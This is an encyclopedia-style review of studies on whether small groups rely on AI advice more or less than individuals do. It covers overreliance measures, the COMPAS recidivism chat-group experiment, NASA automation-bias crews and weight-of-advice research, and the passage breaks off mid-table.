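# Small groups and individuals deciding with AI advice

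## How groups and individuals with AI advice are compared

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and people keep the power to accept or reject it. A loan officer looking at a credit score usually decides alone, while a parole board looking at a risk rating has to talk and agree. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction have studied whether that difference changes how people treat the advice, and have reached conflicting views. Some hold that groups follow AI advice more than individuals do, whether it is right or wrong. Others hold that groups give outside advice too little weight, or that discussion removes bad advice before it does harm. Part of the disagreement is about method, since the same decisions can produce quite different scores under different measures.

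### The basic experiment

Participants work through a series of cases whose correct answers the experimenter already knows. For each case, they see the facts and an AI system's recommendation, then decide. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), 428 people judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with an AI model's answer shown alongside. The model was right on 15 of the 20. The experimenters deliberately chose a mediocre model because one that almost never errs gives too few bad recommendations to study. To compare groups with individuals, experimenters randomly assign some people to decide alone and others to decide together, often in a chat room, and give everyone the same kind of cases and the same source of advice.

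The design comes from older psychology research on advice between people. In this setup, called a judge-advisor system, a "judge" hears the opinion of an "advisor" and then makes the final decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people use AI advice. Seven simulated the AI instead of running one. Twenty recruited lay people or crowd workers (paid online participants), so most results concern ordinary people doing tasks they do not do for a living.

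Experiments differ in group size, usually two or three members, and in the rule for reaching an answer, which probably matters more. Under a consensus rule, the group cannot go on until everyone gives the same answer, so one member can hold up the others until somebody gives way. Under a majority vote in a group of three, two members can outvote the third, who keeps her opinion.

Some experimenters ask each member for an independent judgment, recorded before seeing the AI advice or hearing the other members. Others show the advice immediately. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied trivia teams of up to three experienced players. Each team conferred and gave a joint guess, saw the answers of two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, then talked again and settled on a final answer. Comparing the team's two answers isolates the effect of the AI but not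 the effect of discussion, because no player answered alone.

Researchers must also choose whether to give participants feedback. Participants who learn after each case whether they were right also learn how good the AI is, so their reliance on it changes during the study. One solution is to reveal the outcomes of some practice cases and then stop. Gor and colleagues did not tell a team whether its first guess was right, but players could see the AI systems succeed and fail over the tournament. The teams' error rate on these questions fell from 28% to 18% across rounds, though practice may account for some of the drop.

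### Overreliance, underreliance and accuracy

The two central measures are overreliance and underreliance. Overreliance is the share of cases with wrong AI advice in which the final human decision matches the advice. Underreliance is the share of cases with correct AI advice in which the final human decision departs from it. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) define both this way in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, which compared solo participants with chat groups at predicting whether defendants would reoffend. Lu and colleagues use the same definitions.

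Take an invented example. A person judges ten cases, each with two possible answers. The AI is right on six and wrong on four. She follows it on five of the six and on two of the four. Her overreliance is 2/4, or 50%, and her underreliance is 1/6, or 17%. With only two answers available, rejecting wrong advice means giving the right answer, so she is right on 5 + 2 = 7 cases and her accuracy is 70%. If p is the share of cases on which the AI is right, then

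accuracy = p × (1 − underreliance) + (1 − p) × (1 − overreliance)

and here 0.6 × 0.83 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. For this reason Lu and colleagues treat appropriate reliance (accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong) as the same thing as accuracy. The equation breaks down once there are more than two answers. A trivia team can reject a wrong suggestion and still be wrong. It can also do better than both sources: Gor and colleagues found that teams reached the correct answer in 5.5% of the cases where neither the humans nor the AI had it at first.

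A second person who follows all six good recommendations and three of the four bad ones also has an accuracy of 70%, but her overreliance is 75% and her underreliance is zero. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would rate the two people equally and miss that the second person's accuracy would fall much more if the AI got worse.

Neither measure takes account of what a person thought before the advice arrived. Suppose the first person had written down an answer to each case beforehand, and her ten cases came out like this:

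| Number of cases | AI advice | Her first answer | Her final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | right | right | right |
| 1 | right | wrong | right |
| 1 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 1 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 1 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 2 | wrong | right | right |

She was right on seven cases both before and after the advice, because it led her to correct one answer and change another from right to wrong. Her 50% overreliance comes from two cases, and in one of them she had already made the error without help.

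To separate such cases, Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023 to score only the cases where the person first disagreed with the AI. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that she corrects when the advice is good (one of two here). Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that she keeps when the advice is bad (two of three). Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that use these relative measures, ten that use the plain definitions, and two that use a scheme based on the technology's influence on the decision. Lu and colleagues object that the relative measures need a first answer, which people often don't record in ordinary work. The relative measures also leave out people who abandon an answer the AI agreed with, though they may strongly distrust the AI.

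The same term can also have different formulas. In the appendix to their review, Raees and Papangelis define overreliance as the number of correct first answers that became wrong after the advice, divided by all cases of initial disagreement. For the ten cases above, this formula gives 20%, while the plain definition gives 50%.

A recorded first answer also lets the experimenter compare people's results with the AI alone, the human alone, and the best possible combination of the two, as Ziyang Guo and colleagues point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024). In the invented example, the AI alone scores 60% and the person alone 70%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score 90%, because both are wrong in only one case. Nobody chooses that well, but 90% is an upper limit on what better use of this advice could achieve.

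### Weight of advice and calibration

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way toward the advice, and a count of matches would miss this. The weight of advice measures how far a person moves from the first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far someone moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Someone who forecasts 40 sales, sees a recommendation of 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in their appendix. The measure is common enough that *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* could pool 129 independent samples. According to *In human–machine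 trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, judge-advisor studies typically report a mean of about 0.3, so people on average stay closer to their own estimate than to the advice.

The mean weight can be misleading. If half the participants ignore the advice and half adopt it outright, the mean is 0.5 although nobody moved halfway. The ratio can also become very large when the advice is close to the first estimate. A person who starts at 50, sees 51 and ends at 54 gets a weight of 4. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore excludes cases where the advice is less than five units from the first estimate and restricts every ratio to the range from 0 to 1. The resulting weights were 0.41 for a personal AI assistant and 0.44 for a human expert. Different cut-offs might have changed both figures, so weights from two studies are comparable only if the researchers cleaned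 their data in the same way.

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. A well-calibrated person who says she is 80% sure is right about 80% of the time. Chiang and colleagues measured confidence on a scale from 1 to 5, and Lu and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 7. A rating of 4 doesn't correspond to a particular accuracy, so these researchers use a looser test of whether people are more confident in their correct answers than in their incorrect ones.

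Changes in a group's confidence should also be compared with changes in individuals who receive AI advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), individual participants consulted one, three or five AI advisers and rated their confidence before and after. Confidence rose in most conditions, and the rise came more from the advice itself than from the number of advisers. If a group becomes more confident after seeing advice and talking, some of the increase may come from the advice alone.

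### Three people who talk and three who do not

A group of three uses three people's work, and combining three people's votes often gives a better decision than one person's, even without discussion. The fair comparison for a group that discusses is therefore often a nominal group, in which several people decide separately and their answers are combined by a rule such as majority vote.

Suppose three people like the first person in the invented example make independent errors, and the majority settles each case. Each follows good advice with probability 5/6, so at least two of the three do so with probability 0.93, and underreliance falls from 17% to 7%. Each follows bad advice half the time, so the majority does too, and overreliance stays at 50%. Accuracy rises from 70% to about 76%. A group that discussed its cases and reached 76% accuracy would therefore look better than a lone person,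 even if its discussion added nothing beyond what a majority vote achieves.

Majority voting alone can raise overreliance. If each member of a group of three independently follows wrong advice 60% of the time, the majority follows it 65% of the time. If the individual rate is 40%, the majority rate is 35%. Voting strengthens whichever tendency members already have, so a higher rate of overreliance in groups than in individuals does not prove that members persuaded one another.

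Members of real groups make correlated errors because they see the same advice and the same misleading facts, and this reduces the effect of voting. To avoid assuming independent errors, experimenters can draw three people at random from those who decided alone, take the majority of their actual answers, and repeat the draw many times. If group members recorded their own judgments before discussing, experimenters can also use the majority of those judgments. Pairs that disagree have no majority, so they need another rule.

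Chiang and colleagues describe the older research on groups without AI as mixed. Some studies found groups that beat even their best member (process gain), and others found the opposite (process loss). The single person remains the right comparison when the question is practical, such as whether a court should send a case to one official or to a panel, because the extra votes are part of what a panel provides.

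A group that gives one answer has made one decision, so the unit of analysis is the group rather than the member. Under a consensus rule, all three members have the same final answer. Counting each of them would triple the sample without adding any information, and would make the margin of error too small by a factor of about 1.7 (the square root of three). Chiang and colleagues therefore compared the reliance of 93 individuals with that of 92 groups, although those groups contained 233 people. Confidence is harder to analyze. Each member's rating is a separate data point, but people who have just talked to each other tend to give similar ratings, and a statistical test has to allow for that.

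Repeated decisions by the same person or team also make the effective sample smaller than the number of decisions, because their answers resemble one another. Gor and colleagues recorded 1,440 decisions on whether to adopt an AI suggestion, but only nine teams made them. Lu and colleagues tested reliance across 8,560 decisions by 428 people, who made twenty each.

### Why members change their answers

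A discussing group can differ from a nominal one because its members influence each other. One form of influence is conformity, which means changing one's answer because others hold a different one. In informational conformity, a person changes in order to be right. For example, a member who thinks a defendant will not reoffend hears two others say that he will, concludes that they have probably noticed something in the file, and changes her mind. She would now give the new answer in private too. In normative conformity, a person changes in order not to stand out. The member still thinks the defendant will not reoffend, but she chooses the others' answer because they are waiting and she does not want to be awkward, and she would return to her own answer if asked alone afterwards.

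An experimenter who collects only the group's answer cannot tell normative conformity from informational conformity. Collecting private answers after the discussion helps, since only informational conformity should persist there. A consensus reflects one shared view if the members persuaded each other, but it leaves out information if someone silently disagrees.

People can feel pressure to conform to machines as well. One participant in *More Isn't Always Better* wrote, "If all three AIs disagreed, I changed my answer." The participant seems more likely to have taken the disagreement as evidence of a mistake than to have feared disapproval, since a program cannot think less of someone who disagrees, but the remark does not settle it. When predicting people's incomes, participants were right about 74% of the time with three AI advisers and 71% with one. With five advisers, they were not significantly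 more accurate than with one.

### The early crew experiments

Research on whether a second person protects against a faulty machine predates the current wave of AI. In the late 1990s Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues studied automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. In *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka described a flight simulation with 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in 48 two-person crews. A monitoring aid announced events and told participants what to do, but it missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. Participants knew that the gauges and map were always accurate. Missing an unannounced event was an omission error, and obeying a wrong instruction was a commission error, which is close to what later researchers call overreliance. Participants made on average 1.85 omission errors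 and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each, and a second crew member made no significant difference to either. Explicit training about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors to 2.59, against 3.84 with ordinary training, but did not reduce omission errors. Skitka (2000) reported in a journal article, *Automation bias and errors*, that teams and solo performers were equally likely to make both kinds of error.

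The result is more surprising when the crews are compared with a nominal pair, meaning two people who watch independently. A person who misses 1.85 events in six misses about three in ten, so two such people would both miss the same event only about one time in ten, or roughly 0.6 events in six. The crews missed far more than that. Skitka had suggested one possible reason beforehand, social loafing, which is the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. Another possible reason is that the two crew members were not both free to watch for events. The co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to work through, to simulate other cockpit duties, and only the pilot pressed the buttons. The participants were also students. A companion study at NASA Ames used pilots, but it tested only two-person crews, with no one flying alone, so it could not show whether the second pilot helped.

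## The view that groups follow AI advice more, whether right or wrong

In Skitka's simulator, a second crew member neither helped nor hurt. But some later researchers have found that people who decide together follow an AI system more than people who decide alone, whether it is right or wrong. If this is correct, a court that replaces one official with a panel will copy more of the AI's errors but also follow more of its good advice, so groups wouldn't necessarily decide worse overall. The best evidence for this view comes from the recidivism experiment by Chiang and colleagues.

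### The recidivism experiment

The participants were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. In a first phase, 1,444 workers judged eight defendants without AI help and passed an attention check. A few days later, 326 of them returned for the main experiment. This time they had advice from COMPAS, a commercial tool that Florida, New York, California and other states have used to rate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS gives a score from 1 to 10, and the researchers treated scores of 5 or above as the prediction "will reoffend within two years". The cases were real defendants from Broward County, Florida, so the researchers knew who had reoffended.

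Each case showed eight facts about the defendant, including age, race, criminal record and current charge, beside the COMPAS prediction. Everyone first did practice cases alone and learned after each one whether the defendant had reoffended. COMPAS was right on five of the eight practice cases that counted. The average participant did almost exactly as well, at 63%, so the practice gave people no reason to think the tool was better than they were.

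Participants then judged six formal cases without feedback, either alone or in a three-person chat room where they appeared under animal avatars and had to reach a consensus. Each correct prediction earned a $0.40 bonus on top of the $1 base payment. Some group members left, and the software removed others who had stopped responding. By the end there were 49 groups of three, 43 pairs and 93 individuals.

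The groups' final answers matched the COMPAS prediction on 73% of cases, against 60% for individuals. When COMPAS was wrong, groups followed it 68% of the time and individuals 53%. When it was right, groups departed from it 24% of the time and individuals 37%. All three differences were statistically significant, and the first was about half a standard deviation, conventionally a moderate effect.

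Some of this agreement would have occurred without the advice. In a pilot study, workers who never saw the COMPAS predictions agreed with them on 42% of these cases. Individuals who saw the advice agreed 18 percentage points more often, and groups 31 points more often.

Groups were 15 percentage points more likely than individuals to accept wrong advice and 13 points more likely to accept right advice. Discussion seems to have made people follow COMPAS more often whether its advice was right or wrong. If it had made them better judges of the advice, they would have accepted right advice more often and wrong advice less often. As a result, accuracy hardly changed (58% for groups and 55% for individuals, a difference that was not significant).

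### The accuracy gap by race

COMPAS has a known bias. Among the 30 profiles from which the researchers drew the formal cases, it wrongly predicted reoffending for 44% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 11% of the White ones. Groups followed COMPAS more than individuals did, but their accuracy differed less between Black and White defendants. Individuals judged 48.4% of Black defendants and about 62% of White defendants correctly, a gap of 14 points. For groups, the figures were 56.9% and 58.7%, a gap of 1.8 points.

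Chiang and colleagues take this as a sign that groups used the advice selectively, and they cite earlier psychological research in which discussion reduced bias. The result is weaker than the two gaps suggest. Nearly a third of the narrowing came from groups doing worse than individuals on White defendants. The p-value was 0.028, but accuracy was one of three primary measures of fairness in decisions. Correcting for three tests, as the researchers did for several other comparisons, would have raised the p-value to 0.084, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

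Groups and individuals did not differ significantly on the other two primary measures: the overall tendency to predict reoffending for Black rather than White defendants, and predictions for pairs of "twin" profiles that were identical except for race. So the experiment gives little reason to think that groups spread a tool's racial bias further than individuals do, and only modest reason to think that they correct it.

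### How the advice entered the discussion

The chat logs suggest why groups moved towards COMPAS. Chiang and colleagues read all of them and identified recurring ways members used the prediction. They give examples but don't count how many groups did each thing, so the examples are better evidence of what can happen in such discussions than of how often it happens.

By default, every chat opened with a "risk analysis bot" posting the COMPAS prediction, and members of many groups began by agreeing or disagreeing with it. Some groups then discussed only whether the machine was right about the defendant. Psychologists call the underlying effect anchoring, in which the first answer a person considers influences their later answers.

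Anchoring alone can't explain the gap, because individuals saw the prediction just as early. Discussion would have to strengthen the anchoring, for instance because members who all started from the same answer hear one another repeat it. Chiang and colleagues concede that discussion could just as well weaken it, since a member who disagrees draws attention to other answers. Group members also saw the prediction more often. It appeared beside the defendant's profile and again in the chat, and some members posted it a third time as a reminder. The researchers suspect that the others saw these members as defending the machine's authority and felt some pressure to give way so that the group could finish.

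Other members formed a view from the profile and then cited COMPAS to support it. One argued that a woman with a clean record for 42 years would not reoffend, and added that the machine agreed. This adds support to one side of a disagreement, but nobody can question the reasoning behind it because COMPAS gave no reasons in the chat. Such support can have a strong effect, as Gor and colleagues observed in trivia teams. When one of the two AI systems repeated a team's own wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time. When both systems gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time, compared with 68% on average. The tournament had no solo players, however, so it can't show whether individuals would have been less influenced.

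Lastly, groups used the COMPAS prediction as a tiebreaker. In one group, a member thought that a man charged with stealing a car might reoffend but wasn't sure, and another thought he would not. A third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine," and the first member went along. Nobody had argued that COMPAS was right about this man. The group followed its prediction because the members had to agree on an answer and nobody had to defend this one.

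Groups also rejected the advice. In another case, COMPAS predicted that the defendant would reoffend, and the first member to write thought that it "could go either way". A second member objected that this was only a second offence and that the first had been a juvenile one. The others agreed with her, and the group overruled COMPAS. Chiang and colleagues conjecture from such exchanges in the logs that groups accept the advice when members hold weak and conflicting opinions, and reject it when one member has a firm opinion against it. This would also fit their finding that groups were more confident than individuals when they overturned a wrong prediction.

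### How much a tiebreaker could explain

A rough calculation can test whether tiebreaking has a large enough effect to matter. The calculation does not appear in the paper by Chiang and colleagues, but it uses only their published averages and group sizes.

Suppose that each group member leans towards the COMPAS prediction at the rate at which individuals followed it: 53% of the time when it is wrong and 63% when it is right. Suppose also that members lean independently of one another. Groups of three go with the majority. A pair that agrees keeps its answer, and a pair that splits adopts the COMPAS prediction. When the prediction is wrong:

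three members: 0.53³ + 3 × 0.53² × 0.47 = 0.545

two members: 1 − 0.47² = 0.779

all groups: (49 × 0.545 + 43 × 0.779) / 92 = 0.654

The same steps with 0.63 in place of 0.53 give 0.771 for right advice. The table compares these predictions with the actual results and with two other rules for settling disagreements.

| | Follows wrong advice | Follows right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, observed | 53% | 63% |
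| Threes vote, split pairs toss a coin | 54% | 66% |
| Threes vote, split pairs adopt the AI's answer | 65% | 77% |
| Every disagreement goes to the AI, in threes and pairs | 84% | 91% |
| Groups, observed | 68% | 76% |

Voting by itself barely changes the individual rates, as the coin row shows. Nearly all of the predicted increase comes from split pairs settling on the AI's answer, which in effect counts as a third vote fixed in advance. Breaking ties this way brings both predicted figures within three points of the observed ones. The prediction assumes that no group member persuades another and that none trusts COMPAS more than a lone individual does.

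The fit alone does not show that groups followed this rule, because the margin of error around the observed 68% is about seven points in either direction and many other rules would fit as well. The assumption that members err independently is also unrealistic, since members of real groups tend to err together. If the leanings of two members had a correlation of 0.2, pairs would split on 40% of the cases with wrong advice instead of 50%, and the prediction for all groups would fall from 65% to about 63%. It is also a guess that groups of three decided by majority, since the rules required all three to agree, and in the stolen-car case a group of three turned to the AI.

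Comparing pairs with threes would be a much sharper test. According to the calculation, pairs should follow wrong advice 78% of the time and threes only 54%, a difference large enough to detect even in a small sample. Chiang and colleagues report reliance for the two sizes combined.

### Groups whose members think differently

One of their own results is hard to reconcile with the tiebreaker explanation. The researchers used the eight cases each person judged in the first phase to calculate how much that person's predictions depended on the defendant's race and on whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour. They called this the person's cognitive style. They counted a group as highly diverse if even its two most similar members had styles that pointed in opposite directions, for example because one associated a felony charge with higher risk and the other with lower risk.

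Thirteen groups counted as diverse by this test and 79 did not. The diverse groups matched COMPAS on 60% of cases and the others on 75%, which means the diverse groups relied on it about as much as people working alone. If disagreement led groups to follow COMPAS, groups whose members think differently should have matched it more often than the others, but they matched it less often.

The researchers' definition of diversity makes the puzzle worse. A pair counted as diverse if its two members differed in this way, but a group of three counted only if every two of its members did. Pairs were therefore much more likely to count as diverse, and by the calculation above, pairs should rely on the AI the most.

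Perhaps people with opposite styles also hold firmer opinions, and argue about a case where others would accept the prediction. That would fit the researchers' conjecture about firm opinions. But thirteen groups is a very small sample, the analysis was exploratory, and Chiang and colleagues warn against reading much into it. The diverse groups relied less on COMPAS but were not more accurate. They were also less even-handed than the other groups on the twin profiles, where they tended to rate the Black defendant as lower risk than the otherwise identical one.

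### Advice as neutral ground

A tiebreaker is useful because it belongs to neither side. *Algorithm Aversion in Joint Decision-Making* (Ulqinaku, Cakanlar and Sarial Abi, 2025) tests this idea more directly, in consumer decisions. The paper starts from algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a human's recommendation to an algorithm's. Researchers have documented this aversion mostly in people who decide for themselves, and it is strongest after people have watched the algorithm make a mistake. In some experiments, however, people preferred the algorithm.

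In five studies, consumers chose whether to get a recommendation from an algorithm or a human, either for their own decision or for one they shared with someone else. They showed less algorithm aversion in joint decisions, which the researchers attribute to a stronger preference for neutrality when two people decide together. People were also more likely to use the algorithm when the partners' goals were asymmetrical.

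For example, a couple might want different things from a holiday. A friend who recommends a quiet beach in effect sides with the partner who wanted the beach. An algorithm that recommends the same place looks less partisan, so the other partner might accept the result without feeling that they had lost to someone.

This extends the view beyond one risk tool and one chat room, but people in these studies only chose an adviser, and someone who prefers an algorithm as adviser may still reject its recommendations. Consumer choices also seldom have a correct answer, so they can't show overreliance. Ulqinaku and colleagues add that members of a group may turn to an algorithm because it helps them agree, whatever they think of its accuracy.

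*The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, partly fits the idea of neutral ground. In the experiment, 791 professionals developed product ideas for their own business units, alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI (software that writes text on request). Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Without AI, the pairs' proposals tended to be either technical or commercial, probably reflecting the view of the more influential partner. With AI, the two clusters merged into one. The bimodality coefficient, a statistic for which values above about 0.555 suggest two separate peaks, fell from 0.564 to 0.482.

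The AI may simply have supplied expertise that each person lacked, since people who worked alone with it also wrote more balanced proposals than people who worked alone without it. Another possibility is that it gave the partners material that belonged to neither of them.

The same experiment gives less support to the main claim. The researchers measured how many sentences in each final proposal came almost unchanged from the AI's output. Large shares of both individuals and pairs kept more than 75% AI-written text, and the researchers report no greater reliance in pairs. People may have checked the text carefully before keeping it, so this measure doesn't show whether they accepted wrong answers. Still, if working together generally made people rely more on AI, some sign of it might have appeared here. One possible reason it didn't is that two people writing a proposal can include both of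 their ideas, whereas two people predicting whether a defendant will reoffend have to choose.

### Credit and checking

Groups might also follow advice more because each member feels less responsible for the outcome. At the end of the recidivism experiment, participants saw each defendant's actual outcome and split the credit or blame on a pie chart. Individuals split it between themselves and COMPAS, while group members could also assign some to their teammates. To make individuals and groups comparable, Chiang and colleagues divided each share by the size of an equal share, so an equal share scores 1.

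For correct decisions, individuals rated their own credit at 1.10 and COMPAS's at 0.89, while group members rated their own at 1.01 and COMPAS's at 0.96. Almost all of the difference arose in cases where COMPAS had been right. For wrong decisions, groups and individuals assigned blame in much the same way, so there is no sign that groups used COMPAS as a scapegoat.

These differences are small, and the statistical test overstates how certain they are because it treated about 1,100 ratings as independent, although each person gave several and teammates rated the same decisions. The result may also simply reflect that groups followed COMPAS more often, and so had more reason to credit it when things went well.

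In *Less Deliberate in Teams*, Nizamani, Nizamani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 96 undergraduates in a US data analytics course after each of six assignments. The assignments alternated through the semester between individual homework and stages of a team project, with three of each. Students reported whether and how they had used large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and how they had checked the output.

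Students did not use AI more in teams than alone. About 84% used a language model for their individual homework, but only 40% did so for the first team assignment, before use rose to 75% and then 78%. Of the 95 students whose habits the researchers could compare, 18 normally used a model when working alone but not in teams, and three did the opposite.

Students' checking of the model's output fell and did not recover. When students described how they had checked it, running tests made up 33% of their answers in individual work and 14% in team work. The share of answers saying that they had not checked at all rose from 7% to 33%. Much of that rise came from students who hadn't used a model and so had nothing to check. Among those who had used one, the share rose from 3.7% to 8.1%.

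Nizamani and colleagues suggest diffusion of responsibility as an explanation, with each member assuming that somebody else will catch the errors. This is similar to Skitka's social loafing. If this happens in teams generally, a team would be more likely than a careful individual to accept a wrong answer from a language model.

That is an inference, though, because nobody recorded whether the models' output was right. The first team assignment required only a topic, research questions and data sources, with no code, so there was little to test. The students also reported their own behaviour, and one who ran no tests may have sensibly left them all to a teammate. The study therefore supports a narrower claim than the one about reliance, which is that people in teams may check less of the AI output they do use.

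A related hint comes from the Procter & Gamble experiment, in which participants wrote five ideas and picked one to develop. About half the time, pairs without AI picked the idea that independent evaluators rated best. With AI, both individuals and pairs did so only about 37% of the time, so pairs did not have the advantage in judgment that they had without it. The researchers suggest that people may understand an idea less well when AI helped to write it, or that the AI's praise made them less critical. They also note that participants may not have used AI to make the choice.

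### Weak points in the evidence

In the recidivism experiment, only 71 of the 93 people who worked alone had been randomly assigned to do so. The other 22 had been waiting to join a group, and the software moved them when no group formed in time. These people may differ from the rest, for instance because they logged on at a quiet hour.

This is unlikely to have produced the whole effect. If the other 71 had matched COMPAS as often as the groups did, the 22 would have matched it on only about 18% of cases, yet people who never saw the predictions matched them on 42%. On the practice cases, which everyone did alone, Chiang and colleagues also found no significant difference between the two conditions in accuracy or reliance.

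A more serious problem is that the experiment collected no independent judgments on the formal cases. Everyone saw the COMPAS prediction at once, so the experiment can't show whether a group moved towards COMPAS during the discussion or its members already leaned that way when they entered the chat.

Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, did record independent answers first, and they found that groups were less likely than individuals to abandon a right answer for a chatbot's wrong one. Master's students in Italy solved 19 logic puzzles with a simulated chatbot that was right on 13. With 22 individuals and only six groups of four, the experiment is far too small to overturn the larger one, but it raises the possibility that groups follow advice more only when nobody has committed to an answer before seeing it. Logic puzzles also differ from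 predictions about reoffending, because a member who has found the solution can usually show the others why it is right.

The task and the tool were also unusual. COMPAS was right on just 56.7% of the profiles used in the formal cases, little better than chance, and pilot participants working without it were right on 47.5%. On four profiles in five, at least a fifth of the pilot participants disagreed with the majority.

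If groups follow AI advice more because it settles disagreements in such cases, the effect should shrink on easier ones, where members mostly agree before they consult anything, and in groups that have a chair or can record a dissent. The participants were strangers with no expertise who met once, online, to decide six cases for a few dollars, and they had little to lose by letting the AI decide. A parole board whose members know each other and must sign their names might argue for longer, although they too may want a neutral way to end an argument.

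## The view that groups give outside advice too little weight

The recidivism groups saw the COMPAS prediction before they had agreed on anything. Psychologists have found that pairs who have already agreed on an answer are less influenced by other people's advice than individuals are. People working alone already tend to disregard or underweight valuable advice, according to *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (2026). Pairs who have agreed have a further reason to do so, because each person can take the other's agreement as evidence that they are right. If pairs treated AI advice like human advice, they would follow it less than individuals do, but Chiang and colleagues found that groups followed it more.

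### Pairs and individuals revising estimates

Minson and Mueller (2012) argued in *The Cost of Collaboration* that joint decisions lead people to reject outside information. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Collaboration Can Breed Overconfidence*, they asked 252 people to estimate nine quantities about US geography, demographics and commerce, either alone or in pairs after a discussion. Everyone then saw the estimates of another individual or pair and could revise their own. Participants started each of the two rounds with a $30 bonus and lost $1 for every percentage point their estimate was off, so they had a reason to use good advice.

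Individuals moved on average 32% of the way towards the advice, and pairs only 20%. Members of pairs also reported more confidence in their first estimates, and Minson and Mueller found that this confidence statistically explained the difference in weight. Pairs were no better than individuals at telling whose estimate was closer to the truth, an ability that might have justified their greater confidence. The pairs were marginally more accurate at first, but lost this advantage once everyone had revised. If they had given the advice as much weight as individuals did, their final estimates would have been significantly more accurate.

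The reason talking to a partner has this effect is less clear. When an early version of Minson and Mueller's *The cost of collaboration* appeared online in 2011, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier suggested that people easily think of reasons for their own view but not for another person's, and that two people who agree would have even more reasons to dismiss an outsider. Minson doubted this, replying that a pair's estimate improves even if the two only exchange numbers without arguing. In another experiment, she had explicitly asked people to consider a peer's reasons, and they discounted the peer's estimate even more because they thought the reasons were worse than their own. She thought confidence rises because two people made the judgment together, whatever arguments they exchanged.

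### Whether a pair should move less

In 2013 the psychologists Thomas Schultze, Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt objected that a pair's estimate already contains two opinions. If everyone is equally good at the task and makes independent errors, an individual with one adviser should give each of the two opinions half the weight. A pair with one adviser has three opinions to combine, so the advice should get only a third. By this reasoning, a pair should move two thirds as far toward the advice as an individual, which is close to what Minson and Mueller observed.

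Both sides used a question about the percentage of households that own a pet. Suppose an individual and a pair each start at 40, and a single adviser says 60. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance to the adviser's answer that they move. In Minson and Mueller's data, the average weight given to a single adviser was about 0.32 for individuals and 0.19 for pairs. At those averages, the individual ends at 40 + 0.32 × 20 = 46.4 and the pair at 40 + 0.19 × 20 = 43.8. These weights don't show whether the pair moved too little, because that depends on where it should have ended.

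| | Individual | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 40 | 40 |
| Advice from one person | 60 | 60 |
| Final estimate at the average weight | 46.4 | 43.8 |
| Best final estimate if a pair counts as two independent people | 50 | 46.7 |
| Best final estimate given how accurate the pairs really were | 50 | 50.6 |

If a pair counts as two people, the individual stops 3.6 points short of the best estimate and the pair 2.9 points short, so the pair is no more stubborn than the individual. Schultze and his co-authors reanalysed the whole experiment this way and found no significant difference between individuals and pairs in how far they fell short.

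They did find that both individuals and pairs ignored whether advice came from one person or two. Individuals gave 33% of the weight to a pair's advice and 32% to one person's, while pairs gave 20% and 19%. A pair's advice should count for more, for the same reason that a pair's own estimate should. People seemed to take into account that two people had produced their own estimate, but not that two people had produced the advice.

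The last row of the table comes from the reply by Minson and Mueller (2013). They argued that two people who discuss a question without first writing down their own answers do not contribute two independent opinions, because each quickly starts to share the other's view. To check this, they compared the real pairs with nominal pairs, made by averaging two individuals' separate estimates. The real pairs had an average error of 40.4 percentage points and the nominal pairs 34.4. They also calculated that, to get as close as possible to the correct answers, pairs should have given an individual's advice 52.9% of the weight, and individuals should have given a pair's advice 47.1%. Neither figure differs significantly from 50%, so in this experiment a pair's estimate deserved about as much weight as one person's. By that standard, the pair in the example stops 6.8 points short, and pairs are more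 biased than individuals.

A short calculation, which neither side published, shows that the dispute is about one quantity. Call the correlation between the two members' errors r. If the adviser is equally skilled and makes errors unrelated to theirs, the most accurate final estimate comes from

best weight of advice for a pair = (1 + r) / (3 + r)

With independent members (r = 0), this gives the one third that Schultze and his co-authors proposed. If the members make identical errors (r = 1), it gives one half, close to Minson and Mueller's figure. A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.43.

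The two sides disagree about whether pairs were any worse than individuals at taking advice, but on either account the pairs would have gained by giving it more weight. If pairs had moved as far toward the advice as individuals did, they would have given it 32% of the weight, almost exactly the third that Schultze and his co-authors considered right for a pair.

### Pairs that first estimate alone

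Schultze and colleagues later tested the question in three experiments with about 800 university students. The first repeated the 2012 design with the nine original questions, translated into German, and six new ones, such as the population of Hamburg. The next two added pairs whose members each wrote down their own estimates before talking. These pairs start from two independent opinions, so they have more reason to discount advice than pairs that start talking at once. The table gives the average weight of advice in each experiment.

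| Experiment | Individuals | Pairs that talked at once | Pairs that first estimated alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.23 | not tested |
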